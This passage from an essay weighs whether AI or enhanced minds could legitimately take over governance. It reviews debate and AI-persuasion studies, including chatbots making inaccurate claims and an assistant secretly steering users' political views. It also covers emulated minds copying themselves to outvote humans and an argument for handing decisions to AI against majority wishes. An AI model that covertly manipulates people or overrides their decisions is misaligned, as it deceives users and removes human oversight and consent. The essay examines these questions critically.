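| Rahman and colleagues, sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Debate improved judgement in every group. A single adviser made people with mainstream views less accurate and left Carro and colleagues' participants about as accurate as before. Only the sceptics improved in both formats, and the difference between the formats was not statistically significant for them.

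Among people with mainstream views, debate corrected about as many mistakes as a single adviser did and caused far fewer. When one adviser spoke to them, 42 percent of those who had started with the wrong answer changed it, but so did 36 percent of those who had started with the right one. After a debate, the figures were 43 percent and 13 percent.

The gains were still modest, since the 57.6 percent accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment is not much better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. Accuracy was higher, at 74 percent, among people who rated their confidence after the debate at 75 or more out of 100, including those who judged in groups.

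A large electorate might do little better than these judges, because voters watching the same televised debate would tend to make the same mistakes. Succession would be a single question, and voters would not know whether the better debater had misled nearly everyone about it.

When Carro and colleagues combined the judgements of small groups by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debate to 62.5 percent after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised it to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. If this holds in larger experiments, a citizens' panel on succession should vote privately before its members try to persuade each other.

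Voters might prefer to let an AI system judge the debate for them, but the results for AI judges are less encouraging. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 percent to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 percent to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. There was a further problem in panels of seven copies of one model, where judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. A jury of copies of one emulated mind might have the same weakness as the same-model panels.

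*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. Its experiments used programming and logic problems, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check rather than simply summarising them. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique provided most of the benefit.

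This suggests that, for voters, a long series of televised debates might add little to one good critique. They would still need to be able to check something in that critique. If they could tell only that the enhanced woman and her critic disagreed, they would be in the same position as the judges whom debate did not help.

### What one persuasive adviser can do

Most people who ask an AI system about politics hear from one adviser at a time. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested how much such an adviser can change people's views. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political positions. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

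The conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points. In an earlier test, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message it wrote. A month after the conversations, between 36 and 42 percent of their effect remained.

Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about half a point. The most successful instruction, to provide many facts and pieces of evidence, was 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Models that made more factual claims changed more minds, but their claims were less accurate. When the most persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent otherwise.

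Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. People would move by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. The model would make about 22 factual claims in a conversation, and 30 percent of them, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. In a nine-minute conversation, a new claim would come about every 24 seconds, and few people could check them that quickly.

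The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on the study, said that lies are not more compelling than the truth. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones.

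This makes the enhanced woman more worrying in one respect. She would know more true facts than any existing model and could fill a conversation with only those that favoured AI rule. Voters would then hear only one side, even though a fact-checker would find nothing to correct.

The same month, *Nature* published related experiments on elections by Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the American experiment, in which 2,306 citizens talked before the 2024 election to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful and to rely on facts. According to Polskie Radio, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him. Earlier experiments found that video advertisements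 in presidential campaigns had effects about a quarter as large.

The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one person in ten in those countries and one in 25 in the United States changed their voting intention, and that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others, although all the chatbots had the same instructions to be truthful.

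*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts in written conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI can affect what people do as well as what they think. Voters already face arguers more persuasive than elite human debaters, at least in writing, although being more persuasive doesn't mean reasoning better.

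### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics, and the American participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with features like ChatGPT's and recruited 3,160 people who had used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other users had an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

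The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, these effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention, typically about 54 words long, evidently persuades much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. Users of the secretly persuasive assistant were also slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

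These results are reassuring about secret manipulation in everyday life but less so about a referendum on AI rule. During the campaign, advisers would have constant chances to persuade voters, many of whom would openly ask for advice. But Velez and colleagues expect weaker effects on prominent or polarised issues than on basic income, about which many Americans have no settled opinion. People might hold firmer views about whether humanity should govern itself, or they might never have thought about it.

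Warnings about bias could help voters resist stronger arguers, but could also make them resist correct arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the view that most academic economists hold. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased, so they were less likely to accept expert opinion. A warning that the enhanced woman has a stake in the result would similarly make voters more resistant to her whether she was right or wrong.

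### Whether persuaded voters have consented

A voter's consent can count even if somebody persuaded her to give it. People form most of their political opinions with the help of others, and a patient's consent counts even if the surgeon had to talk her into the operation. It may not count if the surgeon gave her false information about what the operation would do. The inaccurate claims that Hackenburg and colleagues counted therefore threaten consent more directly than the persuasive skill they measured. If voters approved AI rule because an adviser wrongly told them they could end it after ten years, they would not have consented to rule that they could not end then.

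Truthful persuasion raises a different problem, because someone who changes their mind after hearing an argument may not have assessed it. Rahman and colleagues' results suggest roughly how often people would be persuaded even if the argument were wrong. When a single adviser disagreed with them, judges who were wrong adopted the adviser's view 75 percent of the time, and judges who were right did so 51 percent of the time.

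True claims persuaded the judges more often than false ones did. But if the bus driver is like these judges, and at first thinks an adviser who disagrees with her is as likely to be right as wrong, being persuaded by him should make her only about 60 percent confident that he is right. She will probably feel surer than that, because the arguments that changed her mind will seem like good reasons. A more capable adviser could persuade her of false claims nearly as often as true ones. If he persuaded her of both equally often, the fact that she was persuaded would be no evidence that he was right.

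Because persuasion fades, the timing of an irreversible vote also matters. If a conversation moves a voter ten points towards yes, she would probably be only about four points from her original position a month later, going by Hackenburg and colleagues' figures. The result of a referendum held the next day would be permanent, even though much of that shift would not last. A state could instead hold two votes a year apart and require a majority in both. This would filter out the effects of a brief campaign, but not those of advisers who talked to voters throughout the year. Some voters would also have forgotten good arguments along with bad ones by the second vote.

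In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the *Science* and *Nature* studies, Argyle points out that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep their authority. Ideally, the better argument wins, which requires people to have reliable information about many positions. A ban on persuasion would therefore remove something democracy needs. A rule giving each side equally capable advocates would be easier to defend, and the judge experiments provide some evidence that it would help.

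### What a debate about succession could settle

Opposing advocates would help most with the factual parts of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine two AI systems arguing about whether a large piece of software works. One says that a function gives the wrong result, and the other defends it by citing the manual for another program the function relies on. The dispute eventually narrows to which version of that program is installed, which a person can check without understanding the rest of the argument. A debate about whether citizens could shut down an AI government might similarly narrow to who holds a key or which server accepts a command.

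Forecasts are harder to judge, because nobody can look up whether AI rule would still be humane in two hundred years. Even if the debaters narrowed their disagreement to a single assumption, such as whether an AI system would keep its aims as it became more capable, voters might be no better at judging that assumption than the original question.

The rules also rely on each debater wanting to win, but an AI system that would govern the world after a yes vote has a reason to argue the no side badly. For the AI, no prize for winning the debate could outweigh losing the referendum. The case against AI rule should therefore come from someone who would be worse off under it, though voters might struggle to find such a person who is as capable as the enhanced woman.

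Debate can sometimes help with questions of value. The choice between Alaska and Bali depends on what the traveller likes, and debaters can help by telling her relevant facts. Similarly, the bus driver might learn that AI rule would end hunger but also end elections, and then decide which mattered more to her. Her neighbour could hear the same debate, make no mistakes, and reach the opposite conclusion. A better debate should bring judges of a factual claim closer together, since they cannot all be right if they disagree. When voters disagree about values, there may be no correct verdict, and a majority would decide for everyone.

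The holiday example also depends on the traveller's tastes staying the same. A debater who cannot prove that Bali is warm enough might instead persuade her to enjoy the cold. People often revise their values for good reasons, and a ban on arguing about values would leave voters with whatever opinions they started with. But the judge experiments work only because researchers know the right answer in advance and can count how many people moved towards it. If the bus driver began the campaign wanting her grandchildren to govern themselves and no longer cared about it by the end, researchers who had interviewed her at both times could establish that she had changed, but they would have no known right answer to help them decide whether the change was an improvement.

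## A long reflection carried out by enhanced or emulated minds

If voters cannot tell whether a campaign has improved their values or only changed them, they could put off the decision until people have thought about it for much longer. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord recommend such a period of thought, which they call the long reflection, before humanity takes any huge and irreversible step, such as settling other star systems.

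In *The Precipice*, Ord divides the future into three stages, in which people first make extinction very unlikely, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then start to build it. MacAskill, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, imagined perhaps ten billion people debating what has value for 10,000 years, because intelligent people have often been confident and badly wrong. Immanuel Kant, for example, argued for international cooperation but also thought that women had no place in civil society. People today probably hold some beliefs that will look as bad. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years would be a small part of its history, equivalent to seven hours in an 80-year life.

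Ord thinks a few centuries might be enough, and compares the project to the Renaissance, during which ordinary life went on. People would only have to be confident about their general aim before each irreversible step, even if some questions in ethics remained open. MacAskill adds that the reflection might end in a compromise, with different parts of civilisation pursuing different values.

A voter in the referendum on AI rule could support a long reflection without following the enhanced woman's argument. The voter would only have to accept that the decision was permanent and might be wrong.

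### If the thinkers change before they start

The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which the essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes, says that humanity might reflect "with the aid of improved cognitive ability". MacAskill expects "vast intelligence compared to what we have now". He wants the reflection to begin with as few commitments as possible, but thinks that a higher IQ, other things being equal, is good on any moral view. He also hopes that well-informed and perhaps enhanced people would converge on the right answer, if there is one.

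A long reflection is meant to answer, among other questions, whether to enhance people. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* raises the question of whether people who altered human nature in order to think better might already have made the best future impossible. As an extreme illustration, suppose every participant first becomes an emulated mind, because emulated minds think faster and do not die of old age. If ten billion of them then debate whether artificial minds should replace biological humanity and decide against it, the replacement will already have happened.

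Participants might also be biased in favour of whatever made their work possible. The essay suggests that Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it. If a society reached the long reflection by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems, its philosophers would have a motive to conclude that those systems did not matter.

This objection could rule out too much, because earlier choices have shaped everyone who has ever deliberated. Nobody thinks that only illiterate people may judge whether reading is good for us. But literate people remember learning to read, and they can still meet people who never did. The objection is most serious when a change is universal and permanent, because then nobody is left who could report what was lost. That is a reason to leave many people unenhanced, but it does not rule out enhancing some participants.

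Ord says "The rest can wait" about everything that comes after safety from extinction. A reviewer of *The Precipice* replies that some ethical debates cannot be postponed, and the ethics of enhancement looks like one of them if enhanced people will carry out the long reflection.

### What people would want if they knew more

Another way around the problem is to work out what people would decide if they were wiser, without changing anyone. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for an extremely powerful AI. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, to distinguish it from his decision to ask for box A.

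The AI would predict what everyone alive would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer developing together. It would then act where those wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, recommends it only to people who are extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue complicated goals.

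Agreement here is not a majority vote. If 60 percent of people have a weak and confused preference, a strong and clear preference among 10 percent might cancel it. Yudkowsky also measures how far a volition lies from the person's present self:

- At a short distance, she would agree as soon as someone explained it.
- At a medium distance, she would need a long education, after which it would seem obvious.
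- At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

The AI should give a volition less weight as its distance grows, and a wish for something to happen should lose weight much faster than a wish to prevent something. Suppose our distant future selves will probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. By the same rule, the AI should not impose AI rule because wiser versions of the voters favoured it for incomprehensible reasons, but it should listen if they opposed it for such reasons. Later in the paper, though, Yudkowsky worries that such cautious rules could make it too hard to correct the programmers' first attempt.

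The plan claims the agreement of all living people, but in an extrapolated form. Their actual opinions count for something. Yudkowsky also wants the system to replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes are against it. But someone who objects today has no separate right to stop it if the AI predicts that they will change their mind. Yudkowsky considers adding a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but he leaves open whether the system would need one. This judge would accept or refuse the outcome on behalf of everyone else.

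Yudkowsky is much stricter about what people may do to each other. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, his decision is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's volition while Fred protests. Humans are bad at extrapolating what others would want, and they have evolved to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". The enhanced woman would be better at extrapolating than today's politicians, but she might be no less inclined to interfere. Yudkowsky's proposal therefore doesn't permit her to overrule the bus driver on the grounds that a wiser version of the driver would agree with her.

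### One person with as long as he needs

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make a similar idea exact enough to give to a machine. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure that determines its values instead of a list of values. Christiano's procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Record how a particular person responds to many different inputs, and find the simplest mathematical model that fits the record.
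2. Define what that model would do in a favourable environment with enormous computing power and as much time as it wanted.
3. Tell the AI to pursue whatever goal the modelled person would finally choose.

The AI could reason about the likely result without carrying out the whole process, much as someone can tell that the product of a thousand numbers is even, without multiplying them, by noticing that one of them is even. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences, but he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI.

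Yudkowsky's plan starts from everyone's wishes, whereas Christiano's starts from one person's. The modelled person might consult models of other people or give living people a veto. Unless he gives them a veto, they cannot reject his choice. Even the person whose responses were recorded cannot reject it, because the goal depends on the model's conclusion and not on her opinion of it.

Both plans avoid enhancing anyone before the decision, because the wiser people exist only as predictions. (An AI might have to simulate them in such detail that they became conscious, and so create enhanced minds after all.) But under both plans, living people take no part in the thinking.

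### Whether a wiser self can consent for someone

Fred's case is persuasive because someone can tell him where the diamond is, and he will then ask for box B himself. It becomes less persuasive as the imagined self grows less like the real one. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a certain grid of cells that switch on and off would eventually go blank. If enough education would turn the hunter-gatherer into someone like the computer scientist, an AI that served his extrapolated wishes might not help with any wish he ever had.

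A person may also have many possible wiser selves. Yudkowsky expects that Fred, after years of study, might want any of several AI systems, depending on chance events. Where the possible Freds disagree, Yudkowsky would have the system keep options open. That is sensible, but the question of what Fred would want still sometimes has no answer.

The difficulty would remain even if there were only one wiser self and the AI could predict her perfectly, because predicting someone's consent is different from getting it. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation if she had spent ten years at medical school still must not operate while she is awake and refusing. If she is unconscious, he may have to go by what she would have wanted, because he cannot ask her. *Longtermist political philosophy* (Barrett and Schmidt, 2022) mentions hypothetical consent in a similar setting,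 where the people concerned do not exist yet and so cannot consent to anything a state does now.

Voters in the referendum are awake, so a government can ask them. A reliable prediction that a bus driver would vote yes if she were wiser is evidence that AI rule would be good for her, and it may be a reason for her to vote yes. But if she still votes no, the prediction doesn't change her vote.

### Minds that can copy themselves

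If emulated minds take part in a long reflection, somebody has to decide how many of them there are. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly, given enough hardware, and that manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as the minds' work pays for it. They treat this as one way digital minds could acquire extreme moral claims, even if each mattered no more than a human being.

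Suppose there are a million emulated minds and their number doubles every month. After 13 months there would be about 8.2 billion, more than the eight billion humans. If irreversible decisions required a two-thirds majority, the emulated minds would have one only a month later. Even a single mind doubling at the same rate would outnumber humanity in 33 months.

Suppose the emulated minds also think a thousand times faster than people do. A five-year public consultation would last 5,000 years for them. They would wait nearly three hours for the bus driver to ask a ten-second question, and 19 years if she took a week to reply to a letter. They could found, forget and rediscover schools of philosophy between two meetings of a citizens' panel.

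Emulated minds could reverse the referendum by copying themselves. If five billion people voted and yes won by 54 percent to 46, the margin was 400 million votes. A million emulated minds who had voted no could make enough copies in nine months to add more than 500 million votes, then demand another referendum. The yes side would presumably start copying too, and the result would depend on which side could afford more hardware.

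*Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) explains why "one person, one vote" gives no clear guidance when minds can be copied. The paper is about AI systems, not emulated humans, but copying raises the same problem for both. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from Rawls's view that citizens are people with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of what is good in life. They think an AI system could in principle have both capacities without feeling anything, and would then be a person with claims on society. They do not think any existing system qualifies.

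But they reject giving such persons exactly the same rights as humans. Democratic theory assumes that people are easy to count, because each of us has one body and stays the same person over time. An artificial person might split into many copies and later merge them. Suppose one does this on polling day, becoming a thousand voters in the morning and one again by the evening. It seems fair to give it one vote. If the thousand copies had instead lived apart for centuries, made different friends and come to disagree about politics, it would seem unfair to make them share one vote. There is no obvious point between those two cases at which to start counting them separately.

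Several voting rules are possible, but each has a drawback. A state could give each original person one vote and divide it among that person's copies, so 8,192 copies of one woman would each have 1/8,192 of a vote. That removes the incentive to copy, but nobody makes a mother share her vote with her grown children. The state could instead close the electoral roll on a fixed date, as Yudkowsky does by starting from the people alive when the AI begins. This would also exclude later generations of ordinary humans, which would be intolerable in a reflection lasting centuries. Or the state could make every new mind wait 18 years to vote. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would finish that wait in less than a week if it were measured in the mind's own time, but would experience it as 18,000 years if it were measured by the calendar.

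A state could also limit the copying of minds. This would keep their numbers manageable, but it would restrict a freedom to reproduce that most democracies allow their citizens. This restriction seems easier to justify than the others because a copy, unlike a baby, can arrive with her original's political opinions already formed.

None of these rules would deal with the speed of emulated minds. Even with only 1 percent of the votes, they could draft every proposal, answer every objection overnight and set the terms of the debate. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note that Rawls's account of justice assumes people are roughly equal in power and need one another's cooperation. They ask, but don't settle, whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two peoples with agreed relations between them. Two peoples could each keep one person, one vote internally, but a succession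 decision would affect both, so they would still need a way to make it together. The natural way is to give each a veto.

### Who takes part, and who makes everyone wait

Ordinary humans might find a long reflection hard to bear even without competition from faster minds. Ten thousand years is about 500 generations, and *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* doubts that so many people would give up new technology for the sake of descendants they would never meet. The sacrifice could be severe for some, such as a dying man who wanted to become an emulated mind before people had decided whether emulation was wise.

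Defenders answer that the wait would be shorter and less complete. *For A Deep Reflection* reports that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and accepts that freezing progress for 1,000 years is not feasible. It predicts that AI systems will do more useful thinking in a few years than people could do in 1,000. That would greatly reduce the burden on people who have to wait, but leave them less time to take part. If a thousand years of argument takes place in five, most citizens will learn only the conclusion, which will put them in the same position as after the referendum.

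A shorter wait would also be easier to enforce. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that it would not want to wait for everyone else. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues that the fear of this would reinforce itself, because the more likely somebody is to break the agreement, the less anyone gains by keeping it. If the chance of somebody breaking it were one in a thousand each year, the agreement would have a 99.5 percent chance of lasting five years but only about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years.

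The essay concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this, and that creating them would be one of the momentous choices that people wanted to think about first. It slightly overstates the point. Democracies already stop private companies from building nuclear weapons, and they would need strong controls on dangerous technology anyway, since Ord's plan begins by making extinction very unlikely. But controls that are tolerable for five years could be dangerous over centuries. Barrett and Schmidt discuss the argument that an emergency can make unusual powers legitimate, and warn that a government in a permanent state of emergency might never give those powers back.

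Some people doubt that the reflection would be worth the wait. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that good ways of life can be incompatible, so that no amount of thought will combine them. *For A Deep Reflection* answers that careful thought improves decisions whether or not morality has objective answers, just as someone who wants a beautiful garden should plan it first even if beauty is subjective. This seems right, though it is a better argument for thinking for a while than for thinking until everyone agrees.

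Reflection could also make people's values worse. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked MacAskill whether a society that had been lucky in its moral progress might lose it over a thousand years. MacAskill replied that moral progress is not generally a matter of luck, because many forces shape what people believe. One reader of *For A Deep Reflection* worries that people who reason for a long time without trying anything can end up far from the truth, because every step may contain a mistake. He would rather reflect and expand into space at the same time. Similarly, people could reflect on AI rule while trying it in a few volunteer towns that were free to leave.

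### Rule by people nobody appointed

A long reflection needs someone to choose the participants, decide which methods are fair and announce when it is over. In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) accuses MacAskill and the movement around him of claiming to legislate for humanity without anyone's consent. He is criticizing MacAskill's wider project of shaping the values of the distant future, and notes that most of MacAskill's examples of long-lasting values came from conquest.

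MacAskill's supporters can answer that a long reflection is the opposite of conquest, because its purpose is to stop anyone from settling humanity's values too soon. This is a good defense of the wait, since a democracy can end it at any time, but a weaker defense of the conclusion. If enhanced philosophers announce after a thousand years that AI systems should rule, their patience does not give them the right to put the plan into effect, and to think it does would repeat the expert/boss fallacy.

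Barrett and Schmidt find the tension between legitimacy and concern for the distant future "quite stark", because citizens generally have not agreed to or voted for policies aimed at the distant future. Few theorists think a state can become legitimate just by doing enough good.

Barrett and Schmidt report Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments do not rule over future people, because future people can repeal whatever laws they inherit. That reason for leaving them out of today's decisions does not apply to succession, which nobody could repeal, so a long reflection would need some way to represent them. The enhanced might offer to do it, since they can predict better than anyone else what future people will want. But those wishes would depend partly on whether the enhanced got the outcome they preferred.

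### A veto for unenhanced people

One possible safeguard is a second chamber made up only of unenhanced people. None of the works discussed here proposes it. The enhanced could deliberate for as long as they liked and propose anything, but nothing irreversible could happen without this chamber's agreement. It would be a permanent version of the citizens' veto over an AI government, and it would protect the unenhanced better than votes that an enhanced majority or a growing population of copies could outnumber.

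Yudkowsky's rule that it should be easier to stop something than to make it happen supports such a veto. But in discussing the Last Judge, he also asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by much of what Americans accepted in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A chamber of people from 1800 might have blocked some of the best changes of the next two centuries.

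Limiting the veto to irreversible steps would answer much of this objection. A later legislature can repeal a marriage law, so the chamber of 1800 could not have vetoed it. If the chamber wrongly blocked AI rule, the enhanced could ask again later, though the delay might do harm. The enhanced would have a motive to describe every step they wanted as reversible, so the chamber should decide which steps are irreversible.

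The chamber would need time as well as votes. A rule might give it two calendar years to consider each proposal, even if the minds that wrote the proposal experienced those years as centuries. The chamber would also become less representative if most people chose enhancement. After a few generations, its members might be drawn from a small community that had refused enhancement on religious grounds, and their veto would look like a minority privilege. One remedy is to let enhanced people return to their former abilities and serve in the chamber.

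### Enhancement in stages

The post *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* recommends taking humans out of decisions "slowly not abruptly". It argues for making many people wiser and better at cooperating, and says that if all eight billion cannot agree, an agreement among 100,000 people is still better than one among 100. If people later choose to hand control to a single intelligence, they will have reflected first.

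The post is mainly about AI, but a state could take a similar approach to enhancing people. It might give a modest enhancement to 100,000 volunteers chosen by lot, with a promise to reverse it after five years. Friends could say whether the volunteers still seemed like themselves, and the volunteers could say afterwards what they had gained and what they had stopped caring about. The state would offer the next stage only after that.

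A volunteer who returned to normal might remember being certain that AI rule was right but no longer be able to follow the argument that had convinced her. She would have to decide whether to trust her former self, much as the bus driver has to decide whether to trust the enhanced woman. But she would know more than the bus driver about that self's motives, and she would no longer have an enhanced person's stake in the answer. If most returning volunteers still trusted their enhanced judgement, ordinary voters would have better evidence than the enhanced could give them by vouching for one another. If most thought instead that their judgement had been impaired, voters would have some reason to distrust the enhanced.

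The volunteers might refuse to give up their enhancements. Forcing them would be cruel, since they might experience it as brain damage, and letting them stay enhanced would mean the stage was not reversible. A state could accept only volunteers who had agreed beforehand to give up their enhancements, but an enhanced person might reasonably object that someone less wise had made that promise.

Small stages can also add up to a change that nobody would have accepted at the start. As a crude illustration, if people at each of ten stages keep 90 percent of the values of the people before them, the last group will share only about 35 percent of the original values, even though each group would see little difference between itself and the one before. Each group should therefore be compared with people who have never been enhanced, and those people should decide whether the next stage goes ahead.

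### A duty to translate

Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world over to wishes nobody understands, but adds, "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason." Enhanced minds might likewise owe everyone else a reason they can understand. MacAskill wants something similar from AI systems during a long reflection. They could do moral philosophy and offer arguments, while people kept making the judgements themselves or handed them over only gradually. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* expresses the hope that personal AI assistants will help people absorb complicated information.

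A legal duty to translate would go further than any of them. The enhanced could not use an argument to justify an irreversible action until they had put it into terms that unenhanced people could question. They would have to show that the argument was at most medium-distance in Yudkowsky's terms, so that a willing person could come to see its force after some years of study. They would not have to provide a proof of every step.

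The amount of material would be a problem in itself. If a million emulated minds ran at a thousand times human speed and each wrote one page for every day it experienced, they would produce a billion pages every calendar day. Translators would mostly be choosing what to leave out, which would give them great power over the result. Both sides of the debate should therefore employ translators, and each side should be free to publish what the other omitted.

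A translation can also persuade people without helping them understand. One way to tell the difference would be to test listeners on cases the translators never mentioned. Suppose a group of citizens has spent two years on the enhanced woman's argument. Examiners ask them how an AI government that followed her principles would treat a town that wanted to leave, and enhanced people answer the same question separately. If the citizens can usually predict the enhanced people's answers and explain them, they probably understand the argument, whether or not they accept it. If they agree with her enthusiastically but predict no better than people who have never heard the argument, the translation has failed.

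Some arguments may fail every such test because unenhanced people cannot understand their central ideas. Under a duty to translate, the enhanced could still believe those arguments and live by them, but could not use them to justify a permanent decision for everyone else. If one of the arguments was correct, humanity would lose whatever it would have gained by acting on it, and people who had never understood the argument could not know how much that was.

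## Handing the decision to AI systems, and asking the public first

Waiting until ordinary people understand an argument could be harmful if the argument is right. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), thinks we could lose almost all of the future's potential value by waiting. He wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that work out what is right and act on it, even where most people disagree. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants to ban AI that far surpasses humans until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it.

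### The case for a handover

Adelstein expects AI systems to become more virtuous than people, because their designers can aim for virtue, whereas evolution did not. He also expects them to be more intelligent, and fast enough to manage a period when technology changes too quickly for human governments to keep up.

He compares three futures. If AIs discover the correct values, they can use the resources of space to serve those values. If there are no correct values, AIs can still find a compromise among the views people would hold after careful thought. If humans stay in charge, he expects that nobody will guide the future by carefully considered values. He guesses that a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and human control less than a tenth of that, so keeping humans in charge could lose more than 99 percent of the possible value.

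A dispute about population ethics helps to explain these guesses. Suppose a government can create either 100 people with a welfare of 2 each or 10 people with a welfare of 10 each. According to totalism, only total welfare matters, so the 100 people are better, by 200 to 100. According to a critical-level theory, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some level, say 5, so the 10 people are better, by 50 (10 × 5) to −300 (100 × −3). A civilisation that filled the galaxy according to the wrong theory could waste most of what it had or make things worse. Adelstein doubts that humans would follow the right theory even if an AI identified it.

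He would hand over most decisions only to AIs that met six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either from their good behaviour when they could have misbehaved or from research into their inner workings.
- Philosophical aptitude: they look for moral truths and change their minds when they find better arguments.
- No lock-in: they do not make their present values permanent.
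- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are immensely better than humans at thinking.
- Testing: they have made good low-stakes decisions, for instance in running a company, and have then advised humans on high-stakes ones.

Ordinary voters could check some of this. They can see whether a company run by an AI treats its customers well and whether AIs from rival companies agree on a plan. Adelstein suggests governments might require such agreement so that no company can seize power. Philosophical aptitude is harder to check. Adelstein would survey professional philosophers, who could at least confirm that an AI had found mistakes in their own work. But he and the host discuss whether people could recognise philosophy beyond their own level in a podcast from Forethought, the research organisation he was visiting when he wrote the essay.

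The conditions also work against each other. Adelstein would give AIs most decisions only once they were immensely superior, which is when people would be least able to tell whether the AIs had hidden aims.

### Whether a handover would disenfranchise people

An obvious objection is that this plan would take political power away from nearly everyone. Adelstein replies that human government would probably disenfranchise far more beings. He expects almost all future conscious beings to be digital, and fears that humans will ignore their interests as they now ignore those of wild animals. If digital minds deserve votes and greatly outnumber humans, they will eventually make nearly all decisions. He concludes that people could prevent a handover only by denying digital minds the vote.

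He cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. A one-in-a-million chance of helping them all would then be worth as much, on average, as helping a billion beings for each human who lost political power. But a one-in-a-million chance of harming them all would count just as heavily against a handover. People therefore can't use the estimate to decide for or against a handover until they know whether AI rule is more likely to help digital minds or to harm them.

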